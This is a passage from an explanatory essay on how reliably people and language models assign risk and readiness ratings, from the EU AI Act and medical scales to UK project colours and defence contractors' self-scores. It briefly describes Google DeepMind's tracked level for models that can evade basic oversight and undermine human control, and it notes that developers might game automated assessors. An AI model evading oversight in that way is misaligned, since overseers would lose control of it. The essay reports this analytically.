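Olechowski and colleagues interviewed users of readiness levels at seven organisations, and several complained about a lack of agreement between raters, though the study did not measure it. A BP executive doubted that three people working on the same project would give all its equipment the same levels. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews in which everyone had read the definition but understood it differently, so one reviewer would ask for a specific test while another would say that a simulation was enough.

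Part of the problem is that the definitions are loosely worded. They don't specify how to rate a technology that passes some tests and fails others, or whether the tests should cover normal operation or the worst case. The French company Alstom had at least three versions of the scale across its divisions, so the same number might mean different things. Olechowski and colleagues called for research on whether different assessors can reproduce each other's levels.

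Users of technology readiness levels don't seem to regard disagreement between raters as their biggest problem. In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) asked 113 users to compare 15 difficulties by repeatedly picking the most and least critical from sets of five. The imprecision of the scale came sixth and the subjectivity of ratings ninth, behind problems such as how to rate components that have to work together, though the middle ranks were too close to separate reliably. Respondents were sharply divided on subjectivity, picking it as most critical 123 times and as least critical 106 times. One possible reason it didn't rank higher is that a team that agrees each level in a meeting never finds out what its members would have said separately.

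### Few tests of AI risk tiers

The obvious way to test agreement is to have several people independently assign the same AI systems to tiers and then calculate kappa. Few published studies have done anything close to this, either for the European Union's legal categories or for company tiers such as High and Critical. Medicine has much better data on rater agreement, including for scales with a middle category.

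The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and low. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large company who used an online questionnaire to find the right level. Each employee classified a different system, usually their own, so the study can't show whether two people would have given the same system the same level. Eleven of the employees worked while researchers watched, and they struggled with terms that two raters might read differently, such as "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The AI Act defines that term differently from the EU's machinery rules, so an engineer who knew those rules could misclassify a system without noticing.

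Several participants also misread the questions about banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system instead of how it was meant to be used. In the second part of the study, 67 employees worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Many of these difficulties were about whether other EU laws required an outside body to check the product.

In the closest test of agreement, people rated compliance with the AI Act rather than risk level. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision. Six people with legal training attended a session on the Act. Three of them then read each extract and rated the probability that the system complied with one article of the Act, from 1 (very low)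 to 5 (very high).

Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate, and too low to support strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one who tended to give low scores and one who tended to give high ones. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The largest disagreement was over a credit-scoring system, which one expert rated 1 and the other two rated 5. The raters could also mark a case as difficult, but they seldom did, so the marks were a poor predictor of disagreement.

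Raters can agree more closely on a related task. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements into three categories. Their overall kappa was 0.69, but it ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 between individual pairs on particular categories. They did not, however, have to judge evidence about a system. The paper describes 0.69 as "substantial" agreement, while Marino and colleagues call 0.651 "moderate". Words for agreement, like words for risk, are evidently not standardised, so a report on rater reliability should give the figure.

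### Language models as raters

A language model can rate hundreds of systems, so several researchers have tried using one in place of a panel of experts. For *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model and two researchers sorted 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into unacceptable, high or low risk under the AI Act. They agreed on 85% of the uses, a figure that isn't corrected for chance agreement.

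The boundary between the milder categories seems harder to judge. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a model on invented scenarios. The model did well on prohibited and high-risk systems, with scores of 0.87 and 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. It had trouble telling limited risk from minimal risk. The Act lists prohibited and high-risk uses, but a rater has to infer much of the difference between the other two categories.

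Marino and colleagues also gave their 120 extracts to ten models from 2024 and 2025 and compared each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were within one point of the experts' on all but seven extracts. These results don't prove that Gemini agrees with experts better than experts agree with each other, because a median of three scores is steadier than any one person's score, and kappa and alpha are different measures. A language model wrote the extracts, which may have made them easier for other models to interpret.

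The models erred in different directions. o3 mini scored compliance above the median expert in 54% of cases and below in under 2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored slightly lower than the experts on average. GPT-4o also tended to score higher than the experts. Telling it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced this tendency, but its scores then matched the experts less well on every other measure.

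### RAIL's panel of models

In August 2026 Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, proposed a way to stop a model from talking itself into a high readiness rating. They combine three earlier frameworks, including Lavin and colleagues' levels for machine learning, into one scale from 1 to 9. Several copies of the same language model then act as a panel:

1. One copy looks for the most realistic setting in which the system has worked, and proposes a level.
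2. Six others each check one dimension, such as data quality or the legality of using the data. They can cap the level at 6 or 4, but only if they can quote a passage that reveals a problem. If the text doesn't mention their dimension, they set no cap.
3. An ordinary computer program takes the lowest of these numbers. It also applies a cap of 7 if the system belongs to a regulated field and has no stated certification.
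4. A "chief expert", another copy of the model, reviews everything and may lower the result but never raise it.

In the third step, a program applies a minimum rule, because a model judging everything at once may let an impressive result outweigh a serious gap. For example, one student had put an image-processing model on a public server. The first copy treated this as an operating prototype and proposed level 7, but a cap limited the final rating to 4.

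Vasquez and colleagues tested the panel on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. They compared it with a single copy of the model that used three sets of criteria.

| Rater | Criteria | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | NASA's original levels | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| Single model | European adaptation of NASA's levels to AI | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Single model | RAIL's own scale | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
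| RAIL panel | RAIL's own scale | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

They conclude that a single model inflates readiness and that the panel avoids this. The evidence for inflation is in the second row, where the single model used the European criteria and rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype in its real operating environment. The algorithm in one of those six theses had reconstructed only one object with a real camera. The model's output described this as limited evidence but still gave the thesis a 7.

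The finding is narrow, because the same single model averaged only 4.7 with either of the other sets of criteria. Its average was 1.5 levels lower with RAIL's criteria than with the European ones, and using a panel instead of a single model lowered the average by another 0.2. The wording of the criteria therefore seems to have mattered much more than the number of models.

The panel changed two ratings, both from 5 to 4. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, the copy responsible for data quality found a statement that the test images were unevenly divided among the categories, which the single model had missed. Giving each rater one narrow job may help it notice particular problems, but the evidence comes from only two theses.

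The averages also hide disagreement between the two scales. The single model averaged 4.7 with both NASA's levels and RAIL's, but it gave only three of the ten theses the same number on both.

No human experts rated the theses, so nobody knows which column was right. Vasquez and colleagues argue that student projects rarely get close to deployment, which makes a string of 7s implausible, but that doesn't show whether a thesis deserves a 4 or a 5. They also used a single model with one fixed random setting, so the test doesn't show whether the panel would repeat its ratings under other settings. Seven copies of the model can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. The chief expert never lowered a rating, so the test provides little evidence about whether that step is useful.

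According to Vasquez and colleagues, Betancourt and colleagues (2025) built an earlier assistant by training language models on about 2,500 examples, then compared its ratings with those of human experts on eight real prototypes. The assistant matched the experts' readiness level exactly on four and missed by one level on three. Because there were only eight cases, this result is consistent with a true rate of exact agreement anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

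These tests are far too small to justify leaving release decisions to a model. Newer models may well do better, but the teams they assess will have an interest in the result. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documents to get better ratings from an automated assessor. RAIL's program uses fixed arithmetic, but its numbers come from models that read what the team has written, so a team could still influence the result.

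### What makes raters agree more

The evidence best supports clear, observable criteria. In the CVSS study, the official guide required the same answer for two similar attacks because the victim has to do something in both. When the victim had to click a malicious link, 76% of participants answered correctly, but only 58% did when the victim just had to visit an infected page, since many didn't regard an ordinary visit as an action. Stating in the question that a visit counts would probably have helped. It would probably also help if a criterion such as "many hardened systems" specified how many and gave a test for "hardened".

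Worked examples come next. Schnitzer and colleagues recorded which kinds of help their 67 unsupervised participants opened. Examples of classified systems were the most popular, and links to the legal text were the least useful. The study didn't compare accuracy with and without examples, so this is evidence only of what people want. CVSS users who consulted the documents, which include examples, got better results. That may be because the examples helped, or because more careful raters are more likely to look things up. The most useful examples are probably pairs that fall just either side of a boundary, since an obviously harmless chatbot and an obviously dangerous hacking tool would teach a rater little about disputed cases.

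The evidence for training is weaker. Wunder and colleagues found no benefit from the official CVSS courses, but only 11 of their participants had taken the current one and 13 the previous one, too few to detect a modest effect. Marino and colleagues' experts had all attended a training session and still reached only 0.651. Practice on shared cases may work better than a lecture. When Wunder and colleagues sorted 311 written comments from their survey, two researchers first coded 40, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. They then coded all the comments, and kappa was above 0.75 for 11 of the 21 categories and above 0.4 for another seven. They didn't report agreement before the discussion, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Shared cases also make it possible to identify raters who are habitually strict or lenient, as with Marino and colleagues' two outlying raters.

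Raters should also write down their own ratings before they discuss a case. Otherwise the first or most senior person to speak may sway the rest, and a unanimous rating may reflect only one person's opinion. Suppose three reviewers of the security agent write "High", "High" and "Critical". In discussion, they might find that the third counted a poorly maintained hospital server as a hardened target. They can then correct the rating, or rewrite the criterion if it allows both readings. None of the studies above tested whether writing down ratings before discussion improves agreement in later cases. At first, the practice may make a team look less consistent, because it records disagreements that a joint discussion would have hidden.

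## Do intermediate bands help or harm?

Raters would agree more often if they had fewer bands to choose from. Each extra band adds a boundary, and raters can place a case close to a boundary on different sides of it. But a scale with only two bands gives the reader very little information.

### The arithmetic of boundaries

Suppose systems are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in their true fitness for release, and a rater's estimate can be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction. With two equal bands, the only boundary is at 50. Any system between 45 and 55 could land in either band, so 10% of systems are open to dispute. Five equal bands have boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80, which leaves 40% open to dispute. Nine equal bands leave 80% open to dispute.

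Most of these systems would still get the right rating. If all errors within the range are equally likely, a rater misplaces a quarter of the disputable systems, which is 2.5% of all systems on the two-band scale and 10% on the five-band scale.

Systems in intermediate bands are the most open to dispute because these bands have a boundary on each side. On the five-band scale, 25% of the systems in the lowest and highest bands are open to dispute, compared with 50% in each of the three bands between them. Raters will therefore disagree more often about systems in the middle bands, even if they judge them as accurately as those at the extremes.

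The usual reply is that a one-band error does less harm on a finer scale. If the maker of the invented security agent can only release it or wait, a rating error may release an agent that should have been held back. With a middle band for restricted release, the same error would probably release it only to vetted customers. But a finer scale also produces more errors, which can cancel this benefit. If five actions are evenly spaced from full release to a full stop, raters make four times as many errors as with two, and each does a quarter of the harm, so the total harm is the same.

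The finer scale's advantage comes from its correct ratings, which place a system more precisely. A reader who sees only the band and assumes the system is in the middle of it will be off by an average of 12.6 points with two bands and 5.3 with five, including the effect of the raters' errors. So a scale can produce four times as many disagreements and still be more informative.

Real scales are less even. One step may trigger an expensive safeguard while the next changes nothing. Cases also cluster, and if a boundary runs through a cluster, raters will disagree on far more than 10% of cases.

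### Middle categories in medicine

Medical researchers have often measured how well raters agree on scales with middle bands. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, introduced one such scale, RoB 2, in 2019 for judging whether a clinical trial's result is biased. Raters answer questions about five possible sources of bias, such as missing data. An algorithm helps them rate each source, and then the result as a whole, as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

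In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the tool to 70 trials. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16 for the overall rating and ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the separate sources of bias. The raters knew this kind of work well and spent an average of 28 minutes on each result.

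A single kappa for three bands can't show whether the raters disagreed mainly about "some concerns", but the rule for the overall rating gives a reason to suspect they did. According to *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, concerns about one source make the overall rating "some concerns", while concerns about several can make it "high risk". The middle band is therefore narrow, and a rater may end up at "low" by missing one concern or at "high" by finding one more. Small disagreements about individual sources can thus change the overall rating, as they can under the minimum rule.

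Raters using the same three bands can agree much more closely. In a later study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues spent about 40 hours on practice ratings and on writing instructions for one review. Kappa was still only 0.11 for the first five trials they rated with the instructions, but 0.42 for the next 11. The time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Sixteen trials is a small sample, and the raters may have improved through practice alone. The two reviewers of the professional sport programmes reached a kappa of 0.91, perhaps because they belonged to one team and shared its habits.

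Precise criteria seem to help with middle bands too. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* used the older version of Cochrane's tool, whose middle band was "unclear". One question was whether a trial's staff could have known in advance which treatment the next patient would get. The researchers decided beforehand to rate a trial "low risk" only if a central office assigned the treatments or the staff used envelopes that were numbered, opaque and sealed. If the trial's report didn't describe all three safeguards, they rated it "unclear". The researchers' kappas were much higher than those in earlier studies, but agreement between Cochrane's reviewers and outsiders was still poor.

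Breast imaging offers a more direct test, because radiologists have split a middle band into smaller ones. Their standard scale, BI-RADS, uses category 3 for a finding that is probably harmless, 4 for a suspicious one and 5 for one that is very likely to be cancer. Category 4 is divided into 4A, 4B and 4C, which stand for a chance of cancer of roughly 2–10%, 10–50% and 50–95%. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* gives these kappas for radiologists reading ultrasound scans of breast masses:

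| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 as a whole | 0.47 |
| 4A | 0.34 |
| 4B | 0.22 |
| 4C | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.65 |

The radiologists agreed moderately well that a mass was suspicious but much less well on how suspicious it was. Agreement was highest for the top category and lowest for 4B, as expected, because 4B has a subdivision on each side that it can be confused with.

The pattern is less clear on other scales. *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density* compares two readers who sorted the mammograms of 384 women into four bands of breast density. They agreed on 94% of cases in the lowest band, 72% and 62% in the two middle bands, and 69% in the highest, so the highest band was almost as hard as the middle ones. Much of the disagreement arose because one reader had a lower threshold for the top two bands and put 155 women there, while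 the other put 109.

Two sonographers rating masses in and around the ovaries agreed about as often in the middle categories of a four-category scale as in the outer ones. *Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022* reports that they chose the same category for 270 of 282 masses. Agreement was 94.2% and 96.0% in the two middle categories, compared with 97.2% in the lowest and 94.4% in the highest. All 12 disagreements were between adjacent categories, and they were spread fairly evenly, with five at the first boundary, three at the second and four at the third. Only the three at the second boundary crossed the researchers' threshold for treating a mass as suspicious, so the other nine would not have changed that decision.

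Low kappas also need some caution, because a study that includes only borderline cases can produce a kappa that understates how well the raters agree. In *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)*, four radiologists read scans of women whose earlier results had been uncertain. Kappa was 0.21, but another measure of agreement, which is less sensitive to how unevenly raters use the categories, was 0.65.

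So disagreement is often concentrated in the middle bands, but how much depends on the criteria. AI raters are probably more like the users of RoB 2 than the sonographers, because they also read long reports and judge whether the evidence is good enough, whereas sonographers can measure features in an image.

### How many options can people use?

Psychologists have studied the number of options on rating scales since the 1920s, mostly for questionnaires. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mainly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of its service on 11 scales, ten with between 2 and 11 options and one running from 0 to 100. Within three weeks, 129 of them repeated the ratings. They also rated how well each scale let them express their feelings.

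| Options | Correlation between first and second ratings | Lets me express my feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 79.3 |

Scales with two, three or four options did worst, and those with seven to ten did best. The differences in reliability were small, and many were not statistically significant.

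This is compatible with the boundary arithmetic, in which every extra band adds disagreement, because the arithmetic counts exact matches and this result measures correlation. If someone circles 7 one week and 8 the next, the ratings don't match, but the correlation barely falls. Adding options makes exact matches rarer, but it also makes the mismatches smaller. A mismatch between 7 and 8 matters only if a decision changes between them.

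Later work mostly finds that returns start to diminish at about the same point. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* simulated scales with two to nine options and found the optimum between four and seven. The University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019) describes experiments by the psychologist Leonard Simms, who settled on six options, partly because an even number removes the middle one. On a five-point scale, some people choose the middle by default, which gives researchers little useful data.

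The largest recent study found some benefit from offering more answer options. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave a test of career interests to 3,434 Taiwanese school pupils, with different classes using different scales. Reliability rose quickly up to about 7.6 options, then more slowly, and was highest when pupils could mark any point on a line. In their simulations, the number of options mattered more in short tests. Going from three options to seven raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.85 with 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.975 with 61. A release rating is a single answer, so the number of bands might matter even more, although none of the simulated tests was that short.

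These studies don't establish that a readiness scale should have seven bands. The pupils were reporting their own preferences, so they needed no criteria or evidence, and nobody else had to reach the same answer. Preston and Colman cite two older studies that did look at agreement between raters. In a 1954 experiment by Bendig, agreement was about the same with three, five, seven or nine options and fell with 11. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues, agreement rose up to seven options and then levelled off. Neither study gives much reason to go beyond seven bands. The case for more than two or three depends on whether raters can tell the bands apart and whether readers will use the difference.

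### From five colours to three

The British government has tried both approaches on its largest projects, such as railways, warships and computer systems. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which has since become part of a body called NISTA, used to publish a "delivery confidence" rating in five colours:

- Green: success appears highly likely.
- Amber/green: success appears probable, with constant attention.
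- Amber: success appears feasible, but there are already significant issues.
- Amber/red: success is in doubt and the project needs urgent action.
- Red: success appears to be unachievable.

The colours did not come with fixed actions. In answer to a question in Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said it was up to the project's owner, in the first instance, to decide how to respond to an amber, amber/red or red rating.

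From April 2021, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's reviewers gave only red, amber or green ratings, and the published ratings switched to the same three colours in June. According to the authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021 to 22* (2022), the change was meant to sharpen the reviews and make it easier to identify the projects most at risk, so that the authority could focus its help on them.

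The table combines figures from that report, PublicTechnology's *Nick Smallwood looks to enable access to data on best practice* (2020), the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2020 to 21* (2021) and Highways Magazine's *NISTA govt major projects rated unachievable*.

| Rating | September 2019 | March 2021 | March 2022 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 (2%) | 41 (22%), with amber/green | 24 (10%) | 29 (15%) |
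| Amber/green | 18 (14%) | Counted above | – | – |
| Amber | 59 (47%) | 84 (46%) | 170 (72%) | 109 (58%) |
| Amber/red | 32 (26%) | 44 (24%) | – | – |
| Red | 11 (9%) | 7 (4%) | 27 (11%) | 34 (18%) |
| No published rating | 2 (2%) | 8 (4%) | 14 (6%) | 17 (9%) |
| All projects | 125 | 184 | 235 | 189 |

Amber grew from under half of the projects to nearly three-quarters. The number of red projects also rose, to the highest in ten years, which the authority attributed mainly to the new scale. But most of the old amber/red group does not seem to have become red. In March 2021, 28% of projects were red or amber/red. The same share in 2022 would have been about 65 projects, but only 27 were red. The comparison is rough, because 76 projects had joined and 25 had left, but it suggests that more than half of the projects that would once have received a public warning were now rated amber.

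The Institute for Government, a think tank, had been using that warning to follow the share of projects rated red or amber/red, which had reached 32% in one of its analyses. Nobody could continue that series after 2021. Comparisons across the change can also mislead. *Significant issues found with major projects aimed at levelling up the nation* (2022), from APM, a professional body for project managers, reports that the number of red or amber projects rose from 135 to 197 in a year. The 135 excludes projects rated amber/green, but the 197 includes any that would have had that rating on the old scale.

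The authority compared the two years by averaging the ratings, with green worth 1 point and red worth 5. It reported that the average had slightly improved despite the change of scale. But a project that went from amber/red to amber when the scale changed would have dropped from 4 points to 3 even if nothing about the project had improved, and one that went from amber/green to amber would have risen from 2 to 3. The improvement could be partly a result of how many projects moved in each direction. The authority also describes a portfolio with an average of 3 as about 20% "healthier" than one with 3.7, but the ratings are ordinal, so a percentage difference between their averages isn't meaningful.

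The new scale does connect each colour to an action. Under NISTA's *Guide to Preparing an Assurance Review Report*, a green project is ready for its next stage. An amber one can proceed subject to conditions, each with a deadline, and must report back to NISTA and the Treasury. A red one should not proceed until its major issues are under control, and reviewers return within 12 weeks to examine its plan of action.

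In the first year, reviewers gave 30 red ratings to 28 projects. Nineteen of those projects had their follow-up review within the year, and 17 of them (89%) were then rated amber or green. The other two went to a "case conference", where their leaders had to decide what to do next. There was no comparison group, and projects at their worst tend to improve anyway, so the reviews may not have caused the improvement. Moving from red to amber was also enough to count as improved, and amber is a very wide band.

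The old amber/red band also led to action. In May 2020 reviewers rated a programme to build 10,000 prison places amber/red. The authority helped with procurement, risk and cost estimates, and after a follow-up review the programme's rating rose to amber. The authority now holds those follow-up reviews only for red projects. A similar programme rated amber today would get conditions and deadlines instead, which may or may not work as well.

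The British figures therefore support fixed actions more clearly than they support fewer colours. The government could have kept five colours and given each its own action. By 2026 amber had fallen to 58% and red had risen to 18%, so reviewers were evidently willing to use red. But nobody outside government can tell how many of the 109 amber projects are close to red.

### Lower bands at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

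OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium tiers in 2025 because they played no part in its work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead added a band below its existing thresholds in April 2026. Those thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new Tracked Capability Levels cover significant risks that begin at a lower level of ability. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which the company updated for the change, gives the purpose as finding less extreme risks sooner.

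Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two tracked levels. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The critical level for these weapons concerns the same kind of people but severe harm. The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

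| Level reached | What Google DeepMind does before releasing the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | Treats the risk as acceptable |
| Tracked | Adds and tests safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and needs an internal governance body to find that risk acceptable |
| Critical | Does the same, but supports the assessment with a safety case, and recommends a minimum level of security against theft of the model |

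For stealth, the company also repeats the assessment periodically and includes risky uses of the model inside Google. It may then add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

The two companies made opposite changes for compatible reasons. OpenAI removed bands that led to no action, and Google DeepMind added one that does. The added band also makes some rating errors less serious. If raters wrongly place a weapons-capable model just below the critical level, it will probably still reach the tracked level, so the company must test safeguards and assess the residual risk. The main thing missing is the safety case. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, so a model that raters wrongly place below the critical level for cyberattacks counts as an acceptable risk under the framework. Google DeepMind does have a partial substitute, an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before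 a model reaches a critical level.

The new band also adds a boundary, so raters now have to decide whether an attack would be "severe" or only "significant", and whether a risk is "material". The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It has not shown that two teams would put the same model at the same level.

### When a band earns its place

These cases suggest that a scale should include a band only if it changes what someone does. This principle explains why OpenAI could drop Medium, and why the tracked levels are more than labels. Designers can also use it to settle arguments about a proposed band by asking who will act differently and how.

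In breast imaging, doctors normally recommend a biopsy for categories 4A, 4B and 4C alike, so the subdivisions that radiologists agree on least don't change the next step. They can, however, affect what happens after the biopsy. If it finds no cancer, the doctor can usually accept that result for a 4A mass, but for a 4C mass should suspect that the needle missed and consider another biopsy. Merging the three categories because they all lead to a biopsy would remove a distinction that matters later.

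The British colours show that the person who acts may also be outside the organisation. Amber/red had no fixed action, but it helped analysts and members of Parliament see which projects to ask about. AI companies publish their ratings partly for such readers. A band below the lowest threshold would show governments and customers that a model was approaching that threshold, even if the company did nothing new. But if every possible reader counts, the principle rules out almost nothing, because somebody might act on any distinction. The principle is more useful if the designer must name the reader and the action in writing before anyone gives a rating.

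Connecting bands to actions also has a drawback, because raters may choose the action first and then pick a band to fit it, as some of the security experts did with CVSS. NISTA tells its reviewers that the recommendation attached to a colour should not influence their assessment, but this instruction is hard to enforce.

The wording of the criteria can reduce the temptation to choose the middle rating. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Major projects performance reporting 2025* (2026) gives the Australian state's rules for projects that rate themselves. For cost, amber means that a project will probably go 11–20% over its approved budget, and red means more than 20%. For scope, amber means that a risk doesn't yet need a government decision, and red means that it does. The scope criterion makes clear what the colours are for, but a manager who doesn't want to involve a minister can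 simply choose amber. To do the same with cost, the manager would have to lower the forecast, which an auditor could later compare with actual spending.

For the security agent, three bands would match the three decisions: release it, restrict it or wait. Splitting the middle band would make sense if one half required a person to approve every repair and the other required approval only for repairs on servers that hold medical records. If both halves led to the same restrictions, the team could keep one band and describe the difference in a sentence beside the rating. The executive could still read it, and raters wouldn't have to agree on a boundary.

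## Do teams rate their own work too favourably?

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to judge one's own project safer, readier or further along than it proves to be. If most project managers choose amber over red to avoid involving a minister, the ratings as a whole will be too favourable, and collecting more of them won't help. When only one manager does this, it looks like ordinary disagreement between raters. To detect the bias, someone has to rate the same work again on better evidence, and organisations seldom pay for that. The US Department of Defense did so in 2022, when it checked how some of its suppliers had scored their own cybersecurity.

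### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US Department of Defense must meet 110 security requirements from a standard called NIST SP 800-171. Since 2020 they have also had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. Each company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it misses. The lowest possible score is −203.

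The department had reason to doubt contractors' self-scores from the start. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) covered 26 of 12,075 contractors, not chosen at random. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the auditors found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements. The department's standard contract clause, *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), gives every self-score a confidence level of "Low" because the company generated it.

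In 2022 government assessors rescored 16 companies. The companies had given themselves an average score of 56.125, and the assessors gave them −57.75. The gap of 114 points is more than a third of the scale. Even if every disputed requirement was worth the maximum of five points, the average company had claimed about 23 requirements that the assessors did not accept. Nick DelRosso, an official at the assessment centre, presented the results in September 2022, and the compliance firm Etactics reports the figures. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2022) gives the same averages in round numbers.

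The assessors examined only sixteen companies and did not choose them at random, so the results can't show the average error among some 200,000 contractors. Friedman's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* (2022) quotes DelRosso's plan to examine companies that had scored themselves "at a variety of score levels". Nextgov/FCW's *Can small businesses keep up with defense cyber requirements?* (2022) explains that DelRosso particularly wanted to learn about small companies because his centre had mainly assessed large and medium ones.

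The assessors also judged whether each company's security plan made compliance likely, without checking the company's computers. A company with good security and a poor plan would therefore have lost points it deserved. Snodgrass reports an assessor's complaint that too many plans simply repeat the requirement, with lines such as "We have strong passwords". But a company could have described safeguards it never installed, and the assessors would have missed that. So the 114 points could overstate or understate how far the companies had overrated their actual security.

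In the four months after the centre announced the reviews, 156 of the other contractors cut their own scores by more than 100 points, according to Snodgrass. One went from a perfect 110 to −203. These cuts are harder to explain as poor paperwork. No assessor had visited most of these companies, so the prospect of a check apparently made them reconsider. Etactics notes that some other companies raised their scores significantly, and we can't calculate what share the 156 represent without the total number of scores.

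One of DelRosso's hypotheses was that companies had misunderstood the requirements. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a set of official slides by Henderson and Spence (2022), lists the ten requirements that companies most often failed, starting with government-validated encryption and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). According to DelRosso, companies wrongly thought they needed the second proof only when connecting to an outside system. A company that believed this would have overrated itself in good faith. Such misunderstandings may not cancel out, because someone who doesn't know the full extent of a requirement is more likely to tick it than to leave it blank.

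Teams can keep a rating even after learning that it is too high. According to the Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP scored itself 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142, but it didn't update the score until June 2023, after investigators had served it with a subpoena. It later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Prosecutors pick the worst cases, so the 246-point gap isn't typical.

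The problem seems to have persisted. In July 2026 the department put its programme under a 60-day review, just before it was due to extend outside assessments to more companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that, in a vendor-commissioned survey, the average self-score had risen from 33 to 51 while contractors' confidence in its accuracy had fallen by 24 points. However, MeriTalk reports from the same survey that 63% of the contractors who had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all of those had hired professional help to prepare, so their results are a poor guide to how the rest would do.

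The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to AI, because many small suppliers have no security specialist, whereas the leading AI developers employ teams solely to assess risk. But the contractors' criteria were far easier to check than terms such as "sufficiently minimise" or "very low". Clear criteria don't guarantee accurate self-ratings if companies can be 114 points out on a list of 110 fairly concrete requirements.

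### Status reports in software projects

Contractors' scores go to customers, while project managers within a company report to executives, often using the same red, amber and green ratings as the British government. According to Andrew Snow and Mark Keil, a manager may misjudge the project's status, and may then report something different from what he or she believes.

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, measured the second kind of error by asking project managers how often, how strongly and why they biased their reports. The managers biased about 60% of reports and were twice as likely to make the project look better as to make it look worse, so roughly 40% of all reports were biased upward and 20% downward. Using these answers in their model, Snow and colleagues estimated that only 10–15% of the biased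 reports described the project accurately.

These figures rely on a survey in which managers described their own behaviour, and people may understate a habit they find embarrassing. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites the study as finding bias in more than 60% of "the reports examined", but the researchers did not audit reports. The 10–15% figure is even less direct, because it also depends on how often managers misjudge a project in the first place.

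In the 20% of cases shaded downward, the manager might have exaggerated a problem to get more staff, or to look good when the project recovered. Shading downward can even make a report more accurate, if the manager wrongly thinks an amber project is green but reports amber out of caution. An executive who marked down every favourable report by one band would therefore overcorrect some of them.

*Biased project status reports* surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies and found that biased reporting was more likely in projects that were large, important and weakly controlled. This is a problem for anyone who relies on self-ratings, because executives most need accurate ratings for large and important projects. The release of a major AI model is both large and important, though how well it is controlled varies from company to company.

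### The Boeing 737 MAX

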